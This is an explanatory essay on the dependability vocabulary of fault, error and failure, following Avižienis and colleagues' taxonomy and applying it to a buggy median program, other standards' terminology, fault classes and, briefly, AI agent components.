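# Fault and Failure: Avizienis and Colleagues' Taxonomy, Fault Localization, and the Diagnosis of AI Agents

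## Systems, services and specifications

Engineers distinguish a computer system's failure, which is what a user sees go wrong, from the fault, which is whatever someone judges to have caused it. The distinction comes from dependability, the branch of computing that studies whether people have good reason to trust a system's service. It also matters for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task step by step, because it is often hard to tell from a wrong final answer where a long run went wrong.

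*Dependability*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pisa, gives the example of a cash machine that pays out 200 euros to a customer who asked for 20. A technician might well start with the part that counts the notes, but the slides list many other things that can make a computer fail, including a software defect, an operator pressing the wrong button, a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, and a fan too small for its job. The symptoms are especially misleading if the fan is to blame, because the machine overheats on a hot day and a chip malfunctions, but everything works normally again once the machine has cooled down. A technician who arrives the next morning finds nothing wrong, and replacing the chip would not stop the machine from malfunctioning on the next hot day.

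With only one word for both things, someone could report that "the fault went away overnight", which would be true of the wrong payouts and false of the fan. Shrivastava (1985), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on reliable computer systems, observed that people in everyday conversation use "fault", "error" and "failure" more or less interchangeably to mean that something is wrong, and that any discussion of reliability needs more precision. An error is the wrong state of the system that lies between a fault and a failure. Randell (2004), in *Facing Up to Faults*, called separate terms for the three concepts vital, because real systems are complex and badly specified, their boundaries are uncertain, and it is hard to judge what caused what. If so, a definition of failure has to wait until it is clear what a system is, where it ends and what it is supposed to do.

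### A system and its boundary

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as an entity that interacts with other entities. These are also systems, and they include hardware, software, people and the physical world with its natural phenomena. They form the system's environment, and the boundary is the frontier between the system and that environment. The definition is deliberately broad, so that it covers everything from a single logic gate to a network of computers with human operators and users.

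This definition does not specify where the boundary lies. An investigator can legitimately draw it around the cash machine alone, around the machine and the bank's central computer, or around both and the staff who refill the machine.

Avižienis and colleagues describe a system's behaviour, meaning what it does, as a sequence of states. The total state at any moment covers computation, communication, stored information, interconnection and physical condition. A cash machine's state therefore includes the temperature of its chip as well as the numbers in its memory.

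A user is another system, not necessarily a person, that receives service from the system under study, which in that role is called the provider. Service is the provider's behaviour as its user perceives it. The service interface is the part of the provider's boundary where service is delivered. The part of the provider's total state that the user can perceive there is the external state, and the rest is the internal state. The delivered service is therefore a sequence of external states.

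A cash machine's external state includes the screen and the notes in the tray, while its internal state includes the count held in memory and the heat of the chip. The customer can tell that the machine dispensed ten times too much money, but very little else. The machine is also a user, since it depends on the bank's computer to approve the withdrawal. A system can be a provider and a user at the same time, even in relation to the same system.

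### Components are systems too

A system's structure enables it to produce its behaviour. The structure consists of components bound together so that they interact, and Avižienis and colleagues treat each component as another system with components of its own, and so on. This decomposition stops at a component that the investigator treats as atomic, either because nobody can discern its internal structure or because that structure is of no interest and can be ignored. The second reason leaves much to the investigator's choice. For example, a repair crew that replaces whole fans doesn't need to look inside one, but the fan's manufacturer does.

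Every term defined so far therefore applies at every level. The fan has a boundary, a service (moving air), a user (the circuit board it cools) and a specification (so much air per minute), and it can fail. The fan is a component if an engineer draws the system boundary around the whole cash machine, but part of the environment if the boundary is drawn around the circuit board. Avižienis and colleagues list cooling airflow, along with power sources and communication links, as part of the infrastructure that serves a system from outside.

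The line between external and internal state also depends on which system is meant. Airflow is part of the fan's external state because the circuit board receives it, but it is internal to the machine as a whole because no customer perceives it. So "what failed?" has no single answer until someone names the system. The fan stopped cooling the board, the board stopped working in the machine, and the machine stopped serving the customer. Or perhaps the fan met its specification, and the specification was wrong.

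### Function and specification

A system's function is what people intend it to do. Its functional specification describes that function in terms of functionality and performance. The two need separate terms because the description can be wrong.

Suppose the designers of the cash machine specified a fan for air no warmer than 30 degrees, and the bank then installed the machine in a sunny south wall. The fan meets its specification, but the chip still overheats. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a specification fault, because the specification rests on an unwarranted assumption. They also count misinterpretations, inconsistencies, typographical mistakes and omissions of necessary content as specification faults.

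Under the 2004 definition, service is correct when it implements the system's function, whether or not it matches the specification. A system can therefore comply with its specification and still fail.

Judging failure by the system's function rather than its specification makes failures harder to establish. Anyone with the specification and a record of the system's behaviour could check whether the two match. To judge by function, someone has to say what the system was for, and may be able to say it only after seeing the damage. Avižienis and colleagues openly accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". Judging by compliance alone seems worse, though, because a gap in the specification could never show up as a failure, and the customers at the sunny wall would have no grounds for complaint.

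A system needs a second description, which Avižienis and colleagues call the dependability and security specification. It sets limits on how often and how severely the service may fail, for which classes of faults, and in what environment. The specification can itself contain faults, including requirements that are too high. The planned replacement for the United States air traffic control system, known as AAS, started with a limit of 3 seconds of complete outage per year. The new contract of 1994 allowed 5 minutes, a hundred times as much. Avižienis and colleagues give the original figure as an example of an unjustified requirement, the sort that raises a project's cost or contributes to its failure.

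A security policy is also a partial specification. If a system violates it, the system may be wrong, or the policy may not describe what the system's owners needed. Avizienis and colleagues mention a well-known policy that looked satisfactory until a critic showed that it did not class a particular behaviour as insecure.

### How the vocabulary grew

*Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* (2001), by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, traces concern about dependable computing to 1834, when Dionysius Lardner wrote about Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Lardner advised catching wrong results by having independent computers repeat the calculation, preferably by different methods. The builders of the first electronic computers, in the late 1940s and early 1950s, had to use unreliable parts, so they similarly ran two or three copies of a circuit and compared or voted on the results.

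The terminology took longer to settle, and two closely related ideas came to be named with different words, "failure" and "fault". In 1965 W. H. Pierce unified the theory of masking bad components with redundant ones as the concept of "failure tolerance". Two years later Avižienis combined masking with the practical techniques of detection, diagnosis and recovery under the term "fault-tolerant systems".

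In 1980 the IEEE Computer Society's fault-tolerant computing committee and a working group on dependable computing from IFIP, the International Federation for Information Processing, set up a joint committee on "Fundamental Concepts and Terminology". The joint committee at first provided a forum for debate, and seven position papers with rival proposals followed at a symposium in Santa Monica in June 1982. Laprie's later slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, list the papers' authors as Avižienis, Hermann Kopetz, Laprie with Alain Costes, A. S. Robinson, T. Anderson with P. A. Lee, Lee with D. Morgan, and W. C. Carter, whose paper was in a neighbouring session.

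Shrivastava traced Anderson and Lee's definitions to Melliar-Smith's unpublished work and his collaboration with Randell. Melliar-Smith and Randell had already defined a system recursively, as something composed of smaller systems, and failure as behaviour that does not match the specification. The later texts stopped using the specification as the standard for failure.

Laprie drew the proposals together in 1985, in a paper for the same symposium series. Avizienis and colleagues (2004) call it the direct predecessor of their own paper, although its classification of threats and attributes was much less detailed. In 1992 the IFIP group, led by Laprie, produced the book *Dependability*, with 34 pages of English text, an eight-page glossary, and translations into French, German, Italian and Japanese. Its aim was to give "informal but precise definitions" (Laprie, 1992). The book added security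 as an attribute of dependability and covered malicious faults, such as planted code and intrusions, as well as accidental ones. In 1995 Laprie split security into confidentiality, integrity and availability, added faults that people introduce deliberately but without malice, and analysed the problem of inadequate specifications, which the cash machine in the sunny wall illustrates.

The 2001 report condensed the material into a short overview, organised by threats, attributes and means, and sorted faults by six criteria. It also compared dependability with survivability and trustworthiness, two terms then in use, and concluded that all three had essentially the same goals. The report did not define "system" beyond saying that a system consists of interacting components.

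The 2004 paper starts with the more basic concepts of system, boundary, environment and state. Carl Landwehr, who had long headed a computer security section at the US Naval Research Laboratory, joined the three earlier authors, and the paper explains how dependability and security are related. It also increases the number of criteria for classifying faults to eight, includes incompetence as a source of faults, and covers development projects that fail before anyone uses the system.

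The definition of a user changed slightly between 2001 and 2004. In 2001 a user was another system that interacts with the provider at the service interface, which, taken literally, would include intruders. In 2004 a user is a system that receives service, and intruders are a separate part of the environment.

Avižienis and colleagues cared more about the concepts than about the labels. They say they followed common usage in assigning the words "fault", "error" and "failure", since engineers already spoke of fault diagnosis, error correction and failure rates. They also expected the scheme to face some unexpected challenges as people built man-machine systems too complex for them to comprehend. Their example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

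### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps towards a goal and can call tools. The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. The tools are mostly ordinary programs, such as a web search, a calculator or a shell that runs commands. Since the model only produces text, a tool call has no effect until other software, called the harness, acts on it. The harness assembles the prompt, runs the tool named in the model's output, gives the model the result for the next step, stores any memory the agent has, and contains the control loop that continues or ends the run. The trajectory is the ordered record of the model's written reasoning, the tool calls and the tool results in a run. For a question about last year's rainfall in Lisbon, the trajectory might contain a sentence about where to look, a search, the page it returned, a short calculation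 and the answer. The model, tools and harness are all components in the 2004 sense, so each is a system with its own users. The harness is a user of the model whenever it receives a reply, and the person who asked about the rainfall is a user of the whole agent.

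## What failure, error and fault mean

Avižienis and colleagues define a service failure, or failure for short, as "an event that occurs when the delivered service deviates from correct service". They define an error as "the part of a system's total state that may lead to a failure" and a fault as "the adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error".

A failure is an event, so it happens at a particular time. The cash machine fails when it pays out 200 euros instead of 20. Avižienis and colleagues describe this as a transition from correct to incorrect service. The period of incorrect service that follows is an outage, even if the machine stays switched on and keeps paying out wrong sums. The transition back to correct service is a restoration.

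An error is a condition that exists somewhere in the system for some length of time, perhaps a few microseconds in a processor or several years for a wrong address in a customer database. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, meaning that somebody has to judge or suppose that it is the cause.

In their 2004 paper, Avižienis and colleagues define error in two steps. When a service fails, at least one of the system's external states differs from the correct one, and they first call that difference an error. Under this definition, an error could exist only at the service interface, where the user can perceive it. But a fault usually disturbs the state of a component inside the system first, while the external state is still correct. They therefore widen the definition to any part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure.

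The word "may" matters because many errors never reach the interface. It also makes errors harder to identify. To tell whether a number in memory is an error, someone has to know what the number should be at that point and what the system could still do with it.

### How a fault leads to a failure

A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant the rest of the time. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "activation pattern" for an input that makes a component's dormant fault produce an error. Conditions in the environment can also activate a fault, and most internal faults alternate between the two states. The undersized fan in the cash machine, for example, is a dormant fault on cool nights and an active one on hot afternoons.

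An external fault, such as a voltage spike on the power line, comes from outside the system and counts as active straight away. It can usually cause an error only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault, such as missing shielding, that allows the external one to do harm. The 2004 paper calls a vulnerability "necessary" when it first defines the term, but a later passage says "usually". The weaker claim seems safer, because enough radiation would disturb any chip, and it would be odd to call every chip faulty for that reason.

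Normal computation can turn one error into others. If a bank's computer holds a wrong exchange rate, it will calculate a wrong sum in euros and then a wrong balance. This is called internal propagation because it happens within one component.

External propagation takes an error from one component to another that receives service from it. Suppose the bank's computer has calculated that a customer has 500 euros when she has only 50. The wrong balance reaches the computer's service interface when the computer sends it to the cash machine. At that moment the computer's service becomes incorrect, so the computer has failed. To the cash machine this failure is an external fault. The wrong balance enters the machine's own state, and the machine now contains an error too. It fails in turn if it lets the customer withdraw 300 euros. (In the 2001 report by Avižienis and colleagues, one sentence about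 this step has the service running in the opposite direction, apparently by a slip. The 2004 paper has it the right way round.)

In their conference slides *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell draw the sequence as a chain. A fault leads to an error through activation, the error leads to a failure through propagation, and the failure leads to another fault through causation.

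Most real incidents are more complicated than this chain. One fault can cause several errors before anything fails, and some faults, such as a burst of electromagnetic radiation, cause errors in several components at once. Avižienis and colleagues also note that people who investigate a system failure often find several coexisting faults behind it. Someone working backwards from a failure may therefore have to follow more than one branch of the chain.

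An error is detected if an error message or signal indicates its presence, and latent if nothing does. A latent error is a wrong state that already exists, unlike a dormant fault, which is not currently producing one. Both can delay the symptoms. A programmer might introduce a fault in March that no input activates until June. The resulting wrong entry might then stay in a database until a customer complains in December. By that time the June input may be hard to recover, and the programmer may have forgotten the change.

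### When one system's failure is another system's fault

The arrow for causation makes the definitions recursive, since the fault that ends one chain can start the next. The 2001 report gives the example of a short circuit in a chip, which is a failure of the circuit because the circuit no longer performs its function. The short circuit may leave a connection stuck at 0 or 1, which is a fault in the computer that contains the chip. This fault is dormant until the computer uses that part of the chip with an input that requires the connection to have the other value. The fault then produces an error, which may propagate to the computer's service interface. If it does, the computer fails, and its failure is a fault for whatever contains or uses the computer.

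When an error becomes part of a component's external state, the component has failed, but the error is still internal to the system as a whole. So two investigators can correctly describe the same wrong value in different ways. One who has drawn the boundary around the component will report a failure, while one who has drawn it around the whole system will report an error that has not yet caused the system to fail.

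Avižienis and colleagues list three ways the chain can continue from one system to another. Two systems can interact, as the bank's computer and the cash machine do. One system can be part of another, as the chip is part of the computer. Or one system can create or modify another.

People are also systems under the 2004 definition, and their failures when creating or modifying a system can cause faults in it. The 2001 report describes a programmer who fails to write the correct instruction and so leaves a dormant fault in the program. If the programmer is malicious, the fault may be a logic bomb, which is code planted to do damage later, for instance on a set date. Someone writing a specification may fail to describe one of the system's functions. The developers then never build it, and users find out only when their data require it. The writer of a maintenance manual may reason badly and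 print a wrong instruction, a fault that stays dormant until a technician follows it.

An investigator can usually trace such a chain further back, for example by asking why the manual's writer reasoned badly. Where to stop is partly a matter of judgement.

### A program that gets the median wrong

*Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique* (Jones and Harrold, 2005) uses a short program, `mid()`, to demonstrate a method that uses test results to score how suspicious each line is. The program is also a convenient example for illustrating the definitions. It reads three whole numbers and prints their median, the middle number by size.

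In plain words, and with Jones and Harrold's line numbers, it goes as follows:

```
 1   ask the user for x, y and z
 2   set m to z
 3   if y is below z:
 4       if x is below y:
 5           set m to y
 6       otherwise, if x is below z:
 7           set m to y        (fault: should set m to x)
 8   otherwise:
 9       if x is above y:
10           set m to y
11       otherwise, if x is above z:
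12           set m to x
13   print m
```

Line 2 sets `m`, the answer, to `z`, and later lines change it if `z` is not the median. When a run reaches line 7, `x` is at least as large as `y` and smaller than `z`, so `x` is the median. Line 7 should therefore set `m` to `x`, but it sets `m` to `y`. The second half of the program, from line 8 on, is correct.

For the input (5,3,4), line 2 sets `m` to 4. Since 3 is below 4, the run enters the first half of the program, but 5 is below neither 3 nor 4, so lines 5 and 7 do not run. The program prints 4, which is correct. The run never reaches the faulty line, so the fault remains dormant.

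For (3,3,5), line 2 sets `m` to 5. The first 3 is not less than the second, but it is less than 5, so this time the computer executes line 7 and sets `m` to `y`, which is 3. A correct line would have set `m` to `x`, which is also 3. The program's state is therefore the same as it would have been without the fault, so there is no error, and the program correctly prints 3. Under the 2004 definition, the fault is still dormant even though the computer has executed it.

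For (2,1,3), line 2 sets `m` to 3. Although 3 is not the median, this is not yet an error, because a correct program would hold the same value at this point. Since 2 is not below 1 but is below 3, line 7 then sets `m` to `y`, which is 1. A correct program would now hold 2. The fault has become active, and the wrong value of `m` is the error. It is latent because nothing in the program signals it. Line 13 prints 1, so the error reaches the service interface and the program fails.

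The computer executes line 7 whenever `x` is at least `y` and below `z`, but an error arises only if `x` and `y` also differ. The activation pattern is therefore any input in which `y` is below `x` and `x` is below `z`. Three different numbers can come in six orders, and the program gives the right answer for five of them. Jones and Harrold test it on six inputs, including the three above, and it passes five of the tests. Without (2,1,3), every test would have passed, including one that executed the faulty line.

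The programmer could add a check just before line 13 to test whether the result is the median, which it is if at least two of the three inputs are no larger than it and at least two are no smaller. For (2,1,3) the check would reject 1, because only one input is no larger than 1. If the program then gave an error message, the error would be a detected one. This would still be a failure, because the user would not have a median, but the failure would be obvious.

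### A component that fails inside a system that does not

Suppose a programmer changes line 13 to `return m`, so that `mid()` returns its result to another program, `check()`, instead of printing it. `check()` only needs to test whether the median is positive.

```
run mid() and take its result
if the result is above 0:
    print "positive"
otherwise:
    print "not positive"
```

For (2,1,3), `mid()` returns 1 where it should return 2. Its function is to return the median, so this component has failed. The system that contains it has not failed, because 1 and 2 are both positive and `check()` still correctly prints "positive".

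It is less clear whether this failure was a fault for the larger system. The 2004 paper says, without mentioning exceptions, that a component's failure causes a fault in the system that contains it. However, *On Dependability Concepts* (2004), a set of workshop slides, adds a note that component failures "are not necessarily faults to the surrounding system". The note fits this case better, because a fault must cause an error, an error must be able to lead to a failure, and a 1 in place of a 2 cannot make `check()` print the wrong word. Someone could perhaps reply that the 1 was an error until the comparison, but either way the user of `check()` received correct service.

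The fault on line 7 is still there, and other inputs can make the larger system fail. For (2,−1,3), `mid()` returns −1 where it should return 2, and `check()` prints "not positive". The system fails this way only when `y` is zero or negative, `x` is positive, and `z` is larger than `x`. The activation pattern for a system failure is therefore narrower than the one for a component failure. A tester who ran only `check()` would have fewer chances to notice the fault than one who tested `mid()` on its own.

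If a programmer later changed `check()` to also display the median, users would start to see wrong numbers, and the new display code would be the obvious place to look for the cause even though it worked correctly.

### Redundancy and unused state

According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error leads to a failure depends on the system's structure, especially any redundancy, and on its behaviour. Behaviour matters because the system may never need the part of its state that is wrong.

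Designers add protective redundancy on purpose. For example, they could run three versions of `mid()` and have a small voting program choose the answer that at least two of them give. If one version returned 1 for (2,1,3) and the other two returned 2, the voting program would return 2, and the system as a whole would not fail.

Three identical copies would not help, because all of them would contain the fault on line 7 and return 1. Avižienis and colleagues say that identical copies are suitable for physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. Tolerating a development fault that the same input reliably activates requires versions with separate designs. For example, one version might keep the comparisons while another sorts the three numbers and takes the second. Lardner gave similar advice earlier when he recommended repeating a calculation by different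 methods.

Redundancy can also be unintentional, and Avižienis and colleagues think it difficult, perhaps impossible, to build a system with none at all. In the original version of `mid()`, the user types 2, 1 and 3, and the program prints 1 while the three inputs are still on the screen. A clerk who looked at them could see that 1 is not the middle number, although nobody put them there as a check. If the system is the program and the clerk together, this redundancy might well prevent a failure.

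A system's behaviour can keep an error from causing a failure. `check()` avoids failing because it uses only the sign of the result, and the error was in the size. A system can also overwrite an error before anything uses it. Jones and Harrold declare `m` outside `mid()`, so it keeps its value after `mid()` finishes. If a program called `mid()` for (2,1,3), ignored the result and then called it again for (5,3,4), line 2 of the second run would replace the wrong 1 with a 4.

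Voting that silently corrects wrong answers is a form of masking, which helps users but can make the system harder to maintain. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can conceal a gradual loss of the protective redundancy. If one of the three versions goes wrong and nobody notices, the system still gives correct answers, but it can no longer tolerate a second wrong version. Practical systems therefore generally combine masking with error detection. Masking also makes the time of a failure a poor guide to when the trouble began. Users may get their first bad answer only when the second version goes wrong, months after the first one did.

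### How other vocabularies use the words

Outside the dependability tradition, many engineers use the three words differently or don't separate them. Jones, Harrold and Stasko, in *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization*, describe part of debugging as "locating the errors or faults", as if the two were the same. Jones and Harrold's paper on the median program is closer to the 2004 usage. It describes a developer who watches a failed run until the program reaches an erroneous state, then works back along the chain from that error to the fault.

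Avižienis and colleagues accept "bug", "defect" and "flaw" for particular kinds of fault, and "breakdown" and "malfunction" for particular kinds of failure. The word "error" causes the most confusion between vocabularies.

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017) is a vocabulary that three standards bodies publish jointly under the number 24765. It gives "error" three numbered definitions:

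1. a "human action that produces an incorrect result";
2. the difference between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one;
3. an "erroneous state of the system".

For the median program and the input (2,1,3), the error could be the programmer's typing of `y` for `x`, the difference of 1 between the answer and the true median, or the wrong value of `m` in memory. Only the third definition matches the 2004 one. The standard also has an entry for "error seeding", where "error" means a fault. It defines the term as deliberately adding known faults to a program and gives "fault seeding" as a synonym.

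Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, observes that "failure", "error" and "fault" do not have consistent meanings across standards and domains. For AI systems, Khlaaf follows the 24765 vocabulary and treats an error as either an erroneous state or a human action. A fault is the manifestation of an error in a software system. A failure is the end of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to do so within specified limits.

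This definition of failure refers to specified limits, whereas Avižienis and colleagues (2004) judge service by the system's function. It also concerns an ability, which a system can lose while nobody is using it. If the cash machine's dispenser jams at three in the morning, the machine has failed at once by this definition. By the 2004 definition, it has arguably not failed until the next customer asks for money, although one could argue that being ready to pay is part of the service.

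IEEE 1044 is a standard for classifying software anomalies, meaning anything in software that departs from what people expect. The 1993 edition treated "anomaly" as a synonym for error, fault, failure, defect, bug and even "gripe", according to the introduction to the current edition, 1044-2009 (IEEE, 2010). The current edition separates the terms, on the grounds that ambiguity is harder to clear up in written records than face to face. It classifies failures and defects, and treats faults as one kind of defect. The ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 vocabulary takes its definition of an error as a human action from this edition. IEEE made 1044 inactive in March 2020, but the definition remains in 24765, which is still an active standard.

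Andreas Zeller, a computer scientist known for his work on debugging, uses different terms. He says a defect in the code causes an infection in the program's state, the infection spreads as the program runs, and the user eventually sees a failure. Software testing researchers give a similar account, in which a test reveals a fault only if the test reaches the fault, the fault infects the state, and the infection propagates to the output.

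| Vocabulary | A person's wrong action | The wrong place in the program | The wrong state during a run | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | mistake or bad decision | fault | error | failure |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 | error | fault | error | failure |
| IEEE 1044-2009 | error | defect, of which a fault is one kind | no class of its own | failure |
| Zeller | – | defect | infection | failure |
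| Testing conditions | – | the test must *reach* it | the fault must *infect* the state | the infection must *propagate* to the output |

The testing conditions are more informative than the 2004 terms about the runs of the median program. Under the 2004 terms, the fault is dormant for both (5,3,4) and (3,3,5), but the testing conditions distinguish the two runs. The first input does not reach the fault, and the second reaches it but does not infect the state. For (2,1,3), the fault infects the state, and the infection propagates to the output of `mid()` but not to the output of `check()`.

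Error and fault can also come in opposite orders in different vocabularies. Suppose an incident report on the median program includes the sentence "The error caused the fault". A reader who takes "error" to mean a human action will understand that a programmer typed the wrong letter, which left a faulty line in the program. This reader will probably check the code's change history to find out who edited line 7 and when.

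For a reader who follows Avižienis and colleagues, an error normally results from a fault, so the sentence may at first seem backwards. It does make sense one step further along the chain, where the wrong value of `m` reached the service interface of `mid()`, `mid()` failed, and its failure was a fault for the calling program. This reader will look for the input that produced the wrong value and may not think to ask about the programmer. The writer of the report could avoid the misunderstanding by calling the programmer's action a mistake and keeping "error" for the value of `m`.

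## How Avizienis and colleagues classify faults and failures

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints and failures from four, because an incident report can use "fault", "error" and "failure" correctly and still leave readers unsure what to do next. For example, an undersized fan and a logic bomb are both faults, but a bank would protect itself against them in quite different ways.

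### Eight viewpoints on faults

Each viewpoint divides faults into two classes. Four of the viewpoints concern when and where a fault arises and how long it lasts. By phase of creation or occurrence, the wrong letter on line 7 of `mid()` is a development fault, while a power surge during a withdrawal is an operational one. By system boundary, a worn key on the cash machine's keypad is an internal fault, and a wrong balance from the bank's computer is an external one. By dimension, a cracked circuit board is a hardware fault, and a wrong exchange rate in a table is a software fault, since software faults can affect data as well as programs. By persistence, a fault is permanent if it stays until somebody corrects it and transient if it disappears by itself. *Threats to dependability*, another set of lecture slides from Pisa, gives a damaged disk sector as an example of a permanent fault and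 a short power cut as an example of a transient one.

The other four viewpoints concern how the fault came about. Phenomenological cause separates natural faults, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, from human-made ones. Omissions count as human-made faults, so a technician who forgets to reconnect a fan has caused one. Objective separates malicious faults, such as a logic bomb, from nonmalicious ones, such as a typing mistake. Intent depends on whether the person was aware of what they were doing. A designer who leaves out a backup battery to save money introduces a deliberate fault, and one who forgets the battery introduces a nondeliberate fault. Capability separates accidental faults from incompetence faults, which result from a lack of professional competence. An experienced electrician who misreads a wiring diagram causes an accidental fault, while a clerk who does the wiring without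 being able to read the diagram causes an incompetence fault.

### Why there are 31 classes and not 256

Eight viewpoints with two classes each would give 256 combinations. Avižienis and colleagues list 31, mainly because some viewpoints don't apply to some faults. Natural faults occur without human involvement, so they can't be classified by objective, intent or capability. For malicious faults, the objective makes intent and capability irrelevant.

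Other combinations are missing because they make little sense or seem unlikely. All the natural faults on the list affect hardware, and all the development faults are internal and permanent. Every human-made fault that arises during use is external, because the person acts on the system from its environment. That leaves the following:

| Kind of fault | Number of classes | Class numbers | Group |
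|---|---|---|---|
| Development, software, human-made | 4 nonmalicious, 1 malicious | 1–5 | development |
| Development, hardware, human-made | 4 nonmalicious, 1 malicious | 6–10 | development and physical |
| Development, hardware, natural | 1 | 11 | development and physical |
| Use, internal, natural | 2 | 12–13 | physical |
| Use, external, natural | 2 | 14–15 | physical and interaction |
| Use, external, human-made, hardware | 6 nonmalicious, 2 malicious | 16–23 | physical and interaction |
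| Use, external, human-made, software | 6 nonmalicious, 2 malicious | 24–31 | interaction |

The three groups in the last column overlap. Development faults arise during development, physical faults affect hardware, and interaction faults include all external faults. A production defect in a chip is both a development fault and a physical fault, and a cosmic ray is both a physical fault and an interaction fault. Among physical faults, only internal wear (12–13) belongs to no other group.

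The count of 31 combinations is partly a matter of judgement. For example, intent, capability and persistence could combine in eight ways for nonmalicious hardware faults that people cause from outside the system, but the list includes only six. Avižienis and colleagues call their combinations "likely" and allow that there may be more.

### An unchecked buffer and an exploit

A buffer is an area of memory that a program sets aside for incoming data. Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes for a customer's name and copies in whatever arrives without checking its length. If someone sends 200 bytes, the extra bytes overwrite neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the instruction the program should run next. An exploit is a script that takes advantage of this, for instance by sending text that makes the program run the intruder's commands instead of its own.

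The unchecked buffer is a vulnerability, and running the exploit is a second, separate fault. Avižienis and colleagues classify the two as follows:

| Viewpoint | Unchecked buffer | Running the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | development | operational |
| System boundary | internal | external |
| Cause | human-made | human-made |
| Dimension | software | software |
| Objective | nonmalicious | malicious |
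| Intent | nondeliberate | does not apply |
| Capability | accidental (1) or incompetence (2) | does not apply |
| Persistence | permanent | transient (24) or permanent (25) |

The buffer may do no harm for years, because customers have short names. The exploit supplies the input that activates it, the overwritten memory is the error, and the program fails when the intruder takes control. If a programmer adds a length check, the same exploit has no effect. An external fault therefore usually needs an existing internal fault to do harm. Defenders put so much effort into their own software because they can remove its vulnerabilities but can't stop strangers from writing exploits.

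An attack on software can be a hardware fault. Avižienis and colleagues mention an intruder who heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer, causing memory errors that let them get past the software's security. They class this as a malicious hardware fault (22–23). The fault is also external, as is an attack by the system's own administrator when they exceed their rights.

A malicious developer can plant a vulnerability, or an administrator can create one while the system is in use by choosing a wrong setting. Developers may also knowingly leave out a protection because it would cost too much or make the system awkward to use.

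### Bad decisions and incompetence

A protection that developers leave out to save money is a deliberate but nonmalicious fault. During development, such faults usually come from a trade-off that favours cost, speed or ease of use. During operation, they may come from someone who breaks a procedure without realising the damage it could do, or who improvises in a situation nobody foresaw. If staff propped open the cabinet of the cash machine on the sunny wall to cool it, and dust got into the note counter, the open cabinet would be a fault of this kind.

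Avižienis and colleagues observe that people often recognise these faults only after a failure. Until then, the cheap fan is a reasonable way to save money, and in a cool lobby it might remain so for the machine's whole life. A reviewer can find a typing slip by comparing the code with what the programmer meant to write, but can't find a bad decision this way, because the designer meant to choose that fan.

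Incompetence faults are even harder to identify from the system alone. A missing length check looks the same whether a good programmer overlooked it or the programmer had never heard of the problem. Avižienis and colleagues expect that, when the losses are serious, a board of inquiry or a court will have to decide which it was. They extend the idea to organisations, again using the example of AAS, the planned air traffic control system on which its developers wasted $1.5 billion.

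The 2004 scheme uses "accidental" in a broader sense than usual, to cover every nonmalicious human-made fault that isn't due to incompetence, including deliberate ones. It therefore classes a competent designer's bad trade-off as a deliberate accidental fault.

These distinctions account for most of the growth in the scheme. According to *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015), Laprie's classification of the 1990s had five viewpoints and 17 classes. The 2001 report by Avižienis and colleagues had six viewpoints. One of them, intent, had only two classes, deliberately malicious faults and everything else that people do wrong, from slips to considered trade-offs. The 2004 paper splits this viewpoint into objective and intent and adds capability, which brings the total to eight. It also changes the name of the hardware and software viewpoint from "domain"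 to "dimension". The 2001 report had also used "domain" for one of the viewpoints on failures.

The finer division seems worthwhile because different faults need different remedies. Testing should catch many slips, but it won't stop an organisation from taking on work it can't do.

### Faults that are hard to reproduce

Avižienis and colleagues also classify faults by whether an investigator can reproduce their activation, which is the point at which a fault produces an error. They call a fault solid, or hard, if its activation is reproducible, and elusive, or soft, if it is not. The fault in `mid()` is solid because the input (2,1,3) gives the wrong answer every time. An elusive fault might produce an error only under an unusual combination of stored data, heavy load and two requests that arrive almost together.

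An elusive fault in a program is permanent because the faulty code is always there, even though its symptoms come and go. These symptoms look much like those of a transient hardware fault, so Avižienis and colleagues group elusive development faults and transient physical faults as intermittent faults.

In *Fighting Bugs*, Grottke and Trivedi (2007) explain one reason software can behave differently under apparently identical conditions. If an error passes through several other erroneous states before the failure, the user action that activated the fault may have happened long before it. A tester who repeats only the last few steps may therefore not reproduce the failure.

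Software researchers often call the two kinds Bohrbugs and Mandelbugs. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved*, describe Bohrbugs as simple and often easy to reproduce, and Mandelbugs as complex and generally much harder to reproduce. The difference affects the remedy. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, studied faults in the on-board software of 18 space missions. They note that a Mandelbug may not need to be corrected, because retrying after the failure may work. Retrying does not help with a solid fault like the one in `mid()`.

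Avižienis and colleagues claim that most of the development faults left in large and complex software are elusive. This may be too strong, since Chillarege (2011), in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study*, estimated that roughly 20 to 40 per cent of faults in the field were Mandelbugs. That is only one case study, though, and "Mandelbug" and "elusive fault" are defined slightly differently.

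### Several faults at once

A single fault comes from one adverse physical event or one harmful human action. A system has multiple faults when the errors from two or more single faults are present at the same time. The faults are independent if they have different causes and related if they have a common cause.

Whether faults are related matters most for systems that rely on voting. Suppose three teams write separate versions of `mid()`, and two of them misread the same ambiguous sentence in the specification. The faults in those two versions are related, and both versions may return the same wrong number, which then outvotes the correct one. Avižienis and colleagues call errors similar when the detection mechanism in use can't tell them apart, and they call the failures that result common-mode failures.

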